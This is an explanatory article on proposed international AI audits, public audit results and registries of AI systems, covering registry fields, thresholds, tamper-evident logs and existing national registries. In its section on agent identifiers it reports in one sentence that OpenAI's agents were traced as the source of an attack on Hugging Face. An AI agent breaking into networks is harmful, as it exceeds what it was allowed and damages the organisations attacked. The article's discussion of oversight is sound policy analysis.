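# International AI audits, mandatory publication of results, and a global registry of AI systems in use

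## What AI audits, public results and registries are

A proposed international audit regime for artificial intelligence would require companies to list the AI systems they have in use in a shared public registry. Independent auditors would check those systems against common standards, and the results would have to be published. As of December 2026, there is no global registry, no global audit and no worldwide duty to publish results. National laws, voluntary schemes and technical prototypes provide parts of such a regime, and since 2023 scientists, governments and, later, the heads of AI companies have called for more.

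The parts work in a fixed order. A company that wants to put a system into use first enters it in the registry, so that authorities know the system exists and which company is responsible for it. An auditor then examines the system against stated criteria and reports a finding, which is published beside the system's registry entry without trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. Because AI systems keep changing after release, someone checks again later and corrects the record if the old finding no longer holds. A single country could do all of this on its own, but the last step requires authorities in other countries to accept the result, so that the company doesn't need a separate audit in every country where it has customers.

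### A hiring tool in three countries

In an invented but ordinary example, a software firm in one country, the vendor, sells a service that screens job applications. The vendor has not trained any AI of its own. Its service sends each CV to a large language model that a company in a second country trained and rents out over the internet. The customers are employers in a third country, whose recruiters use the service's scores to decide whom to interview.

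The *AI model* here is the language model, the trained program. The *AI system* is the whole screening service, which includes the model, the vendor's instructions for it, the software that reads the CVs, any safeguards, and the page that shows recruiters a ranked list of names. The difference matters because the same model can rank applicants fairly under one set of instructions and unfairly under another. A *developer* trains a model or builds a system, so the model company and the vendor are both developers. A *deployer* puts a system to use, as the employers do here.

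Other documents define these roles differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent proposal for audits of the leading AI companies, reserves "developer" for firms that train the most capable models or significantly extend what those models can do. Under this definition, the vendor would probably count as a deployer, and the proposal would not cover it.

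### Evaluations, audits and who carries them out

An *evaluation* is a test or set of tests of what a model or system does. A tester might feed the screening service a thousand pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and measure the gap in scores. An *audit* is an examination against stated criteria that ends in a reported finding. It may include the name test, but the auditor must also decide whether the gap breaks a rule and whether the version tested is the one recruiters use. An auditor may also look beyond the software, for instance at who in the vendor's office can change the instructions and whether anyone logs the changes.

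Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, sorts audits by what they examine: the model, the application, or the way an organisation governs both. Each can find faults that the others miss. For example, a model audit might show that a language model associates certain names with certain jobs, an application audit might show that a hiring service gives applicants with those names lower scores, and a governance audit might show that the vendor knew. All three miss some effects. For instance, no examination of the software will show that people have stopped applying for jobs because they expect a machine to reject them.

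Who conducts an audit matters as much as what they examine. In an *internal* audit, the company's own staff check its work. They have the best access and can fix faults early, but Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, note that outsiders do not regard such audits as independent and rarely see the results. Diakopoulos would not use the word "audit" when the team that built the product does the checking. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (2025) argues that internal auditing "easily becomes safety-washing".

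In a *contracted* audit, the company hires outsiders and agrees on terms with them. Much of the deeper outside testing of leading models has worked this way. According to Brundage and colleagues, the contracts are custom, the public rarely sees their terms, and developers can substantially influence when the testing happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes the results.

The proposed regime needs *third-party* audits, which are done by an auditor independent of both developer and deployer. The line between these and contracted audits is not sharp, since companies also pay their financial auditors, whom most people still call independent. Who chooses the questions and who can suppress the findings is probably a better test of independence than who pays. Some external auditors have no contract at all. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American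 courts used to predict reoffending, and reported racial bias against defendants of colour. Outsiders can do this kind of uninvited audit only once a system is in use. Before release, as Diakopoulos points out, they need either an invitation or a law that gives them access.

There is some evidence that outside testers find safety problems. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found problems in unreleased models and that the developers then fixed them. These are individual successes with developers who had agreed to take part, so they provide little evidence of what an auditor would find at a company that had not agreed.

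### Why each part needs the others

A country could set up a registry without requiring audits or publication of results. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes something close to this, a minimal list of advanced models that would let governments see what exists. The proposal leaves out licences and mandatory standards to avoid slowing innovation. This is a reasonable first step, since an authority can hardly regulate systems it doesn't know about. But such a list repeats what companies say about themselves. If the form has a box for "tested for bias", a vendor can tick it without anyone checking. The Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework, an international scheme that the OECD blog article *Bridging frameworks* compares with EU law, also relies on reports that developers write and submit voluntarily.

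Without a registry, auditors see only the systems of those who come forward, and the systems most in need of an audit may be ones nobody has reported. An authority that knows of three audited screening services cannot tell whether employers are using four such services or four hundred. There is also a competitive problem, because audits cost money. Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some developers take part, the careful ones bear the expense while the public remains exposed to the others' systems.

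If the results stay private, an audit may still help the vendor, but a rejected applicant or an employer choosing between two services learns nothing from it. Outsiders also cannot know whether someone softened or withheld bad findings. Publication can be partial. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a summary or redacted report and giving the full text to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. They doubt that openness could replace auditing, because many of the relevant facts are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret.

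Brundage and colleagues estimate that a correct finding can also become misleading "within days or weeks". For example, the model company might replace its model with a newer version overnight. The service would then rank people differently, although the vendor had changed nothing, and last month's audit would no longer describe it accurately. The International Dialogues on AI Safety is a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* says that testing before release is not enough, because it is hard to predict at that stage how advanced systems will interact with users and with one another.

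Audits, published results and a registry together produce only information. Somebody still has to act on it, such as a regulator who can order a product off the market or an employer who cancels a subscription.

### Which authority can see what

The screening service shows why the last step, acceptance abroad, is more than a convenience for companies. The example assumes that each country's law lets its authority inspect firms only on its own territory.

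| Authority in | What it can obtain | What it cannot reach alone |
|---|---|---|
| the model company's country | training records, internal test results, the model itself | the vendor's instructions; the fate of any applicant |
| the vendor's country | the instructions, scoring rules, logs and customer list | the inner workings of the model; the employers' final decisions |
| the employers' country | applications, interview and hiring records, complaints | the vendor's code and logs; the model |

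Suppose that older applicants in the third country notice they have stopped getting interviews. The authority there can collect hiring records and confirm the pattern, but it needs the vendor's logs, which are abroad, to learn the cause. The vendor may not know the cause either, because it rents the model. The authority in the model company's country could inspect that company, but it has little reason to because nobody in that country has complained. As Diakopoulos observes, auditing a whole system may require access to several firms at once.

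Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if that model has also been audited. This seems too strong for some findings. An auditor who submits CVs that are identical except for the applicant's age will detect a gap in scores even if nobody has examined the underlying model. But the auditor cannot establish from the outside what causes the gap or whether it will persist after the next update.

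Law can extend an authority's reach somewhat. Verma and colleagues describe how the EU's AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk, applies to sellers outside the EU and provides for such systems to be registered in an EU database. Foreign vendors do not want to lose the EU's large market, and most countries lack that leverage. A speaker at the UN in 2026 cited a preliminary scientific assessment that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, have no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance. If the employers are in one of those countries, the authority there may depend almost entirely on what others have checked and published.

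### From account books to AI

Other industries have long relied on outside checks, usually adopted after something went wrong. The United States made approval of medicines before sale compulsory only after a sulfanilamide medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation is a partial exception. Industry leaders championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which made some certification compulsory, because they thought flying would not be profitable until people trusted it. Makers of consumer goods paid laboratories such as Underwriters Laboratories to certify products that buyers might otherwise avoid. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who now runs an institute that promotes AI audits, gives the everyday example of vacuum cleaner batteries, which independent laboratories have tested so that they do not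 catch fire.

Financial auditing is the closest model for AI audits because it lets outsiders read a company's confidential records and publish a conclusion that other people rely on. It is also the main warning, because the American energy company Enron and the German payments firm Wirecard both collapsed despite being audited. Brundage and colleagues cite both as examples of what happens when auditors get most of their income from a few large clients.

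Proposals to bring these practices to AI internationally multiplied in 2023 and took two approaches, one of which focused on social impact. In July the Carnegie Council (2023), an ethics institute in New York, published a plan for a Global AI Observatory that would keep a registry of the systems with the largest effects, judged by how many people they affect, for how many hours, and what is at stake. A related Carnegie Council submission, *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance*, proposed adding a record of each system's testing and updates to help the many countries that lack the resources to evaluate systems themselves.

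The other approach bases registration on what a model can do. In October 2023, IDAIS (2023) called for mandatory registration of models above a capability threshold and independent third-party audits of their developers. The statement placed both duties in domestic law and asked developers to share their risk assessments with authorities, which falls short of publishing them. The Carnegie Council's registry would include a popular CV-screening service, while a capability-based registry might list only the underlying model.

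Governments moved more slowly. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 of them and the EU agreed to promote credible external evaluations (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit*). In February 2025 the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body, published recommendations for a global auditing framework. IPIE (2025) observed that existing audits rarely involved independent auditors. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist.

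The companies' public position shifted that summer. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had each published a plan for regulation. All three wanted independent testing and a US-led body, but disagreed about the US government's role in it.

In September 2026, leaders and ministers of about twenty countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the office of the President of the Republic of Finland. They asked for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and common standards. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could make verification possible, which implies that no such institution exists.

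The newest text is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine governments and nine companies had signed, according to the Dutch government's list. The signatories promise to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. There is no penalty for a signatory that does nothing, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the pledge lacks teeth. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither the United States nor China had signed the September call when it came out. Both countries joined a statement on trustworthy AI after a summit in New Delhi, but it contains no binding commitments, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*.

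If the signatories build the Paris repository, it could hold test protocols, risk assessments and stress-test results for the most advanced models. It would not list systems in use, so it would leave out the screening service and the employers who rely on it, though it might include the language model inside the service.

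## What a global registry would record and how it would identify a system

A registry record for the CV-screening service would have to show a rejected applicant who has never heard of the vendor which company to complain to. It would also have to show an authority whether the last audit covered the version that recruiters use today. *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records* (Reilly, 2026) sets out, field by field, a record for AI systems in use. It is one author's draft, not an agreed standard, and was submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet.

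### The record, field by field

The record starts with the legal name of the company responsible for the system and an address where someone can deliver a claim. A court needs both, so a brand name is not enough. Reilly would also record who inside the company is accountable, but by job title, to keep personal data out of a permanent record.

The next fields record the underlying model and its version, "as known to the operator" in the wording of Reilly's draft. This qualification matters when a vendor rents its model, because the model company might change it without notice. The purpose field gives the system's use, in this case ranking job applications. Companies may add a risk class, but Reilly warns that this shows only how the company classified its own system.

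"Places of use" can mean the places where computers process and store the data, which Reilly's draft records, or the countries where the affected people live. A global registry needs to record those countries too, because their authorities will receive the complaints.

The audit field should give the auditor, the date, the result and the version examined, since a "yes" alone would be almost worthless. Reilly would add a digital fingerprint of the audit report, so that nobody could later replace the report without being noticed. Incident entries give the kind and scale of harm without naming the people affected. The last field is the date of the most recent change.

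With invented details, the record for the screening service might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | SYS-40718 | everyone |
| Responsible company | the vendor, its company number and an address for legal papers | everyone |
| Underlying model | rented language model, version of 14 September 2026 | everyone |
| Purpose | scores and ranks job applications; a recruiter decides | everyone |
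| Places of use | one country, 312 employers | everyone; employers' names only for authorities |
| Applicant data used | CVs, work history, postcodes | authorities |
| Audit status | passed name and age tests on 2 June 2026, with the model version of 11 March | everyone; full report only for authorities |
| Incidents | 8 July 2026: about 400 applicants received no score; corrected after two days | everyone |
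| Last change | 14 September 2026, new model version | everyone |

The dates are the most informative part because they show that the service passed its audit in June and that the vendor has since moved to a model version the auditor did not examine.

### Models, systems or deployments

This record describes a system. A registry could instead list only models, which would keep it short, but the applicant would find the language model and nothing about the vendor. Or it could list every deployment, meaning each employer's use of the service. Reilly's definition comes close to this, because it counts one model used for two purposes as two systems and makes the organisation that operates each system responsible for its record. The applicant could then look up the employer, but 312 employers would file nearly identical forms.

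The sensible compromise is probably to link three records. The model company files one for the model, the vendor files one for the service that points to the model's record, and each employer adds a line that points to the service's record. *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability* (Buckley, Byrne and colleagues, 2023), which has since been revised, proposes a data format that can trace AI through the supply chain in this way.

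### What triggers registration

Each proposal sets a threshold for registration, because a registry of every AI system would fill up with systems such as spam filters. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that developers register models near or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank separate from the Carnegie Council, published the proposal.

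McKernon and colleagues, whose paper Hadfield co-wrote, put numbers on the idea in 2024. Under their example thresholds, a developer must register a model before public release if any of these holds:

- training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations;
- the training data contained at least 10<sup>14</sup> tokens, which are words or pieces of words;
- the model uses at least 10<sup>12</sup> parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) while running;
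- training took at least 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and the model either learned mainly from data on a dangerous field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or has been shown to make work in that field easier.

The thresholds are based on size because a developer can count operations, whereas McKernon and colleagues judged the available tests of dangerous capabilities inadequate. Hadfield (2026) gives another reason in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*: the threshold should mark where the government's knowledge ends, whether or not danger begins there. For either purpose, the thresholds will become outdated as better training methods get more capability out of the same computing, and McKernon and colleagues accept that governments would have to keep revising them.

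Thresholds of this kind miss the screening service because its vendor has not trained a model. Buckley and colleagues would in principle register every commercial system that poses a risk to society and choose its tests according to its intended use. This would cover the vendor, but somebody would have to decide which uses are risky. The Carnegie Council's plan would count the people affected. That number could help identify harmful uses that nobody had thought to list, but only after release. A global registry therefore probably needs a size or capability trigger for models and a risk trigger for systems, with the number of users as a backstop.

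| | Hadfield and colleagues (2023) | McKernon and colleagues | Buckley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies register | large generative models | the most advanced models, grouped in families | systems and models, by intended use |
| Test results | known capabilities | results of whatever tests the developer ran | standard measures chosen by each country |
| Who can read them | government | government; the public can check only whether a model is registered | the public, as far as each country allows |
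| Main pressure to comply | a ban on using unregistered models | buyers must check registration; fines | public comparison, plus each country's law |

The two model registries share an author, so their agreement is not independent support. They differ more sharply over tests. Buckley and colleagues give invented records for two hiring systems, one showing that race influences the scores directly and the other showing that it influences them through the applicant's postcode. An employer could compare the two systems only because both were given the same test. McKernon and colleagues left out standard tests because they thought the science was too immature in 2024, but they would add them once better tests exist.

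### What counts as a new version

Developers release many variants of a model, and requiring a full form for each would overload the registry. McKernon and colleagues would let developers group similar models into a family and describe only the most capable members in full. A new version needs a full submission if it exceeds the family's previous maximum by, for example, 20 per cent in size, computing or training data, or by a similar margin on a test of dangerous capabilities. Otherwise the developer reports only its name. If the largest model in a family took 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, a successor that took 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> would need the full form, but one that took 2.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> would not. Models released more than two years after the family's first registration must start a new family. Developers must confirm or correct their entries twice a year.

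The rule has a loophole if each version is compared only with the one before it. A developer could double a model's size through four successive increases of 19 per cent without making a full submission. Comparing each version with the last one the developer described in full would close the loophole.

The 20 per cent rule is of little use for systems. The vendor could change one sentence of its instructions, such as "prefer candidates without career gaps", and alter the ranking of thousands of people without changing the model's size. A system therefore needs a new version number whenever its model, instructions, tools or purpose change, even if only some changes call for a new audit. In Reilly's scheme, the company files a short revision that contains only the changed fields and points to the entry it replaces. The old entry stays, so an investigator can reconstruct what the record contained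 on the day an applicant was rejected.

*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) suggests a stricter identifier, a fingerprint computed from the model's parameters. The fingerprint changes if any parameter changes. But the vendor cannot compute it for a rented model, because only the model company has the parameters.

### Public and confidential fields

McKernon and colleagues would keep almost everything confidential. Test results could show criminals what a model can help them do, and training details are trade secrets. The public could look up only whether a given model is registered. This would suit a government that wants to track the technology, but an applicant also needs to know the system's purpose, its audit status and which company is responsible for it.

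Whether to publish the employers' names is harder to decide. Applicants have a strong interest in knowing them, but the full list would reveal the vendor's customers. The registry could let people look up one employer at a time, although a competitor could still reconstruct the list through repeated searches.

Reilly's draft lets a vendor hide a field but prevents the vendor from changing it later. It uses a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from any text. Changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and there is no practical way to work back from a hash to an unknown text. For each confidential field, the vendor adds a long random number, called a salt, to the content and publishes only the hash of the two together. Without the salt, anyone could uncover a yes-or-no field by hashing both answers and seeing which one matches. If an authority later asks for the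 field, the vendor hands over the content and the salt, and the authority checks that they produce the published hash.

### Linking national registries

A single global registry would require governments to agree on every field and on who may read it. Buckley and colleagues propose linking national registries through shared identifiers instead. Their model is the system of company identification codes used in finance, in which a global foundation delegates administration to local bodies.

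Suppose the vendor registers the system in its home country, and the office there assigns it the number SYS-40718. The employers' country opens its own record under the same number and adds an age test that its law requires. If that country later suspends the service, authorities elsewhere can find the suspension under the number they already use, and each decides for itself whether to act. The registries need some fields in common, but any country can add others. Company accounts already use a reporting format that allows such national variations.

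The weak point is duplicate registrations. A vendor could rename a suspended product and apply for a new number in another country, so the offices would have to search one another's records before assigning a number.

The shared number also has to lead to a particular installation. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes global identifiers, which work anywhere on the internet, from local ones, which work only within one provider's domain, and recommends a way to get from a global identifier to a local one. With that link, an authority could go from SYS-40718 to the vendor's internal account number for one employer, and from there to the right logs.

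### A log that reveals tampering

Foreign authorities will not rely on a registry whose operator can secretly rewrite it. Websites faced a similar problem. Browsers check that a site is genuine by means of certificates, and a careless or dishonest issuer can give one to the wrong party. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, describe public logs of these certificates that anyone can inspect. An AI registry with 1,000,000 records could use the same method:

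1. The registry calculates a hash of each record, which gives 1,000,000 hashes.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 500,000. It repeats this to get 250,000, then 125,000, and so on. After 20 rounds one hash is left, called the root. (Twenty rounds are enough because 2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576.)
3. It signs the root and publishes it with the date.
4. To prove that the vendor's record is in the list, the registry supplies the hash that was paired with it in each round. That is about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash has the usual 32.
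5. The applicant's software hashes the record, combines the result with the first of the 20, hashes again, and continues to the top. If it arrives at the published root, the record was in the list.

If the operator later alters a record, the root no longer matches the one that others have saved. The same structure, called a Merkle tree, can also prove that a newer log contains everything in an older one, as Laurie and colleagues explain. A dishonest operator might still show different roots to different people, so Reilly wants operators to send the root to an independent timestamp service every day and to deposit it in an independent archive.

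None of this proves that a record is true. The vendor can write that "a recruiter decides" when recruiters never open the low-ranked CVs, and the 20 hashes will confirm that the false statement is in the list. Reilly says a register can at least make a lie "fixed in time and attributable".

The hashes also cannot prove that the list is complete, because an unregistered system leaves no trace in it. Reilly proposes that operators regularly state which parts of an organisation the register covers, how they look for unregistered systems and what gaps they know of. An investigator could compare that statement with purchase records or network traffic.

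The designers of certificate logs intend browsers eventually to refuse any certificate missing from the logs, so that issuers have to log them all. For AI, a duty to check registration before buying would play the same role. Hadfield (2026) compares it to an employer's duty to check that a new worker may legally work in the country. Suspending a registration would then work as an off-switch, because customers would have to stop using the model. Hadfield suggests that software might check the registration each time it calls the model, but then one mistaken suspension could halt every service built on that model. The duty to check before buying also does little about an employer that builds its own screening tool, because no sale takes place.

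### Identifiers for AI agents

AI agents are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, for example by sending emails or buying things. They are hard to register because they can copy themselves. If the screening service became an agent that started a copy of itself for every vacancy, a record for each copy would quickly go out of date.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish "thin" identification, which ties each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which tells one agent from another. A public registry mostly needs the thin kind. The registry they propose would list a new type of company, owned by people and run by AI, but the same mechanism could work for ordinary firms. The company holds a secret key, and the registry publishes the matching public key. An agent signs its actions with the secret key, and whoever deals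 with it checks the signature against the registry. Copies of an agent can have limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100, and nobody has to decide whether two copies are the same agent.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more private version, designed at a workshop that August. Each agent carries a pseudonym that, like a licence plate, means little to a passer-by but can be traced by the registry to a person or company. A separate profile lists the agent's models, the tests they have undergone and what the agent is allowed to do. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes three levels of registration, from a bare identifier to one backed by a financial bond.

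*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that attackers could steal identifiers or use them to single out particular agents and users.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu think industry could start adopting agent identifiers without new legislation. Arbel and colleagues expect voluntary adoption to fall short, partly because the victims of an accident never chose to deal with the agent, and partly because some businesses prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. Their argument is stronger. Investigators eventually traced a recent attack on the AI company Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents, but an agent breaking into a network is unlikely to present its identifier. Identifiers help most where banks and cloud providers refuse agents that lack one, but if refusal is voluntary, competitors that accept any agent will undercut the businesses that refuse.

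Existing law offers little help. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the EU's register does not cover agents outside the listed high-risk uses, and these are probably most agents.

### Cost, security and open-weight models

McKernon and colleagues answer the objection about cost by asking mainly for information that developers already have, and only twice a year instead of four times, as the US government proposed in 2024. That answer works well for a few wealthy developers but less well for a small vendor with customers in ten countries, which would benefit more from the shared records and automated tests that Buckley and colleagues propose.

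Security is a more serious worry, since a registry of confidential details would attract spies. McKernon and colleagues cite the 2015 breach of the US government's personnel office, which affected 22.1 million records, and would leave out the location of data centres and most details of hardware. Reilly's salted hashes would protect more, because the confidential content stays with the company and a thief who broke into the registry would find only hashes. But an authority must then rely on the company to keep the content and hand it over.

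Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the hardest case because suspending a registration does not switch off the copies people already have. Some of these models now count as frontier models, although Hadfield wrote in early 2026 that they were too small. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads a model for internal use should have to check its registration. Without that requirement, an employer could avoid the check by running a downloaded model on its own computers.

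A registry can record who released the original model and the fingerprint of its parameters. Modifying the model changes the fingerprint, so the original record will not identify the altered copy. A business that uses the copy, for example in a hiring tool, is easier to find. If registration were required for risky uses, the business would have to register the tool whichever model it used.

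## How complete existing AI registries are

No registry in operation holds a record like the one described above for every AI system in use, but several governments run partial ones. A system may be missing altogether, or its record may have empty fields or describe a version that its owner dropped a year ago. Governments usually announce the number of entries, which does not measure any of these problems, and in most cases nobody knows how many systems ought to be listed.

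| Registry | What it covers | Duty to register | Latest count | Who writes or checks the entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | high-risk systems | law | none; due to open in the second half of 2027 | providers write them; authorities can ask for evidence |
| China's generative AI filings | services that could sway public opinion | binding rules | 868 services and 530 applications (April 2026) | internet regulator's offices process them before listing |
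| Dutch Algorithm Register | algorithms used by public bodies | no general legal duty as of July 2025 | 1,421 (April 2026) | the public body itself |
| UK transparency records | tools used by public bodies | government policy, for central departments | 136 (undated) | the public body itself |
| US federal inventories | federal agencies' uses of AI | law and budget-office rules | 3,611 (for 2025) | agencies; Congress's audit office has reviewed them |
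| AI Agent Index | widely used AI agents | none | 30 | outside researchers |

### The EU database of high-risk systems

The EU has the broadest registration duty in this group, but its register is empty so far. *Article 49* of the EU AI Act requires a "provider" to register each high-risk system before putting it on the market. The provider is the company that sells the system under its own name, which for the CV-screening service is the vendor. The duty covers systems for sensitive uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring, education and law enforcement.

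Public authorities must also register their own use of such a system. Private employers need not, although a recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 71* lets them do so voluntarily. A job applicant rejected by a city council could therefore find out that the council uses the system, while one rejected by a private firm would find the vendor's entry but probably nothing about the firm.

Most of the database will be public and machine-readable under the European Commission's text of *Article 71*. Police, migration, asylum and border systems go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can access. The form for that section omits the description of the system's data and operating logic, so even the authorities learn less from it about some of the systems that can do people the most harm. Systems that help run critical infrastructure go on national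 lists instead.

The public form, as set out in the European Commission's text of *Annex VIII*, covers the provider's address, the system's purpose, an outline of its data and logic, the EU countries where it is available, and whether it is still on sale. It has no field for the underlying model, for incidents or for the date of the last change. The vendor would leave the field for an outside body's certificate blank, because among the listed uses, only biometric systems are currently assessed by such bodies. It would upload its own declaration that the service meets the law.

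Providers must also register a system that falls within a listed use but that they judge not to be high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission proposed to drop this duty, and IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports that industry largely welcomed the idea while civil society groups and some legislators feared an enforcement loophole. *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines*, by the law firm Travers Smith, notes that the final deal kept the duty. The critics had a good point, because if exempt systems did not appear in the database, an authority could not tell a company that had judged itself exempt from one that had ignored the law.

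The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, shortened the form for these systems by deleting two fields, one for a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and one for the countries where the system is on sale. The public will see which exemption a provider relies on but not why the provider thinks it applies. Authorities can still request the full reasoning.

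The same regulation postponed the main rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. It did so because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published one of the standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its researchers keep up to date.

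It is unclear whether companies already have to register, though this matters little until the database opens. Henning (2026), in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, pointed out that the amendment did not postpone the article containing the duty to register, so the duty could have begun on 2 August 2026, a year or more before the database opens. A company could reply that the amendment did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, so there is nothing to register yet.

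Even after the database opens, it will miss many older systems. The Act applies to a system that was on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the vendor sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design without registering it. The screening service rents a model that changes every few months, so the vendor and the authorities could easily disagree about whether a new model counts as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

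### China's filings

China already has two mandatory filing procedures for private companies. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain that companies file certain algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and generative AI services with its provincial offices. A chatbot needs both filings, while a product without generative functions needs only the first.

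By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed China's national filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Local offices had registered another 435 applications built on models that other companies had filed. By the end of February, the totals had reached 796 filings and 481 registrations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China announced 72 more filings and 49 more registrations for March and April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), bringing the totals to 868 filings and 530 registrations.

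These two lists come close to the linked records for models and systems that the previous section recommended. A vendor that rents a filed model registers its application locally without repeating the model company's filing. Products already in use must also prominently display the model's name and their filing or registration number. Users can therefore notice a missing number without searching a database, which no other registry here makes possible.

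The totals make the scope look wider than it is, because the duty covers only services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A CV-screening service that only recruiters see might well fall outside it. The totals are also cumulative, so they presumably still include services that have closed. They don't show how many services went live without filing, which an outsider could learn only by sampling products on sale and checking for a filing number.

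### The Dutch and British registers

The Dutch and UK registers list the systems that public bodies use, regardless of who built them. The Dutch register is much larger. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows that it grew by 37 per cent, from 1,034 published descriptions in July 2025 to 1,421 in April 2026. The number of participating organisations grew by only 8 per cent over the same period, from 471 to 507, so most of the new descriptions probably came from organisations that had already joined.

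Organisations that register nothing are a bigger problem. *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter* (2025), a statement from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that more than half of municipalities had registered nothing. Some may have had nothing to register, but that is unlikely to explain most cases, since Dutch local authorities use software to check number plates and process address changes. The authority asked for a law requiring all government organisations to register their algorithms.

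Ministries have set their own targets, and their letters to parliament show where the gaps are. The Dutch Ministry of Finance planned to list the eligible algorithms of the tax and customs services in 2025, but those of the benefits agency only in 2026. The public had especially strong reason to want the benefits agency's entries, because the agency's false fraud accusations against parents led the Dutch government to resign in 2021. The ministry also exempts a category of algorithms from publication.

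In May 2025 the register held five algorithms from organisations under the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science (2025). Some autonomous bodies in the same field had told the minister that they were using or developing high-risk systems or other algorithms that greatly affect people. The minister has no authority over them and could only urge them to publish. Struycken, the state secretary for justice, also left independent supervisors out of the justice ministry's count because they register separately. Apart from high-risk systems, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs aimed only for each of its organisations to publish at least one algorithm by the end of 2025, with a fuller list to follow by March 2026.

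Some entries lack information or may be out of date. In the Algorithm Register, Amsterdam's general entry on software that recognises shapes in images, such as rubbish in the street, has "Field not filled in" under impact assessment. Another entry, for a municipal service that handles declarations and changes of personal details, was last edited in August 2025 and was listed as "In development". Readers can't tell whether that record is out of date or the project is slow. A rule that each organisation must confirm its entries twice a year, like the one McKernon and colleagues propose for models, would settle such cases with little effort.

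Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form on which public bodies explain how and why they use an algorithmic tool. The government made it compulsory for central departments in 2024. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), a post on the Data in government blog, reported 59 records, up from six twelve months earlier.

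The government then promised to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every in-scope tool that departments had identified by March 2025. It met the target, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site that gives a total of 125 records. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic Transparency Corpus* has 136 records from 73 public bodies; this count is undated but appears to be more recent.

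Meeting the target is an achievement, but it covered only the tools that departments had "identified", so a tool that a department overlooked in its own search didn't count as missing. The promise also left out the public bodies attached to departments. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages the wider public sector, including councils, police forces and hospitals, to take part. It also allows exemptions where publication might, for instance, endanger safety, hamper law enforcement, harm someone's commercial interests or help people to game a process.

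### Federal inventories in the United States

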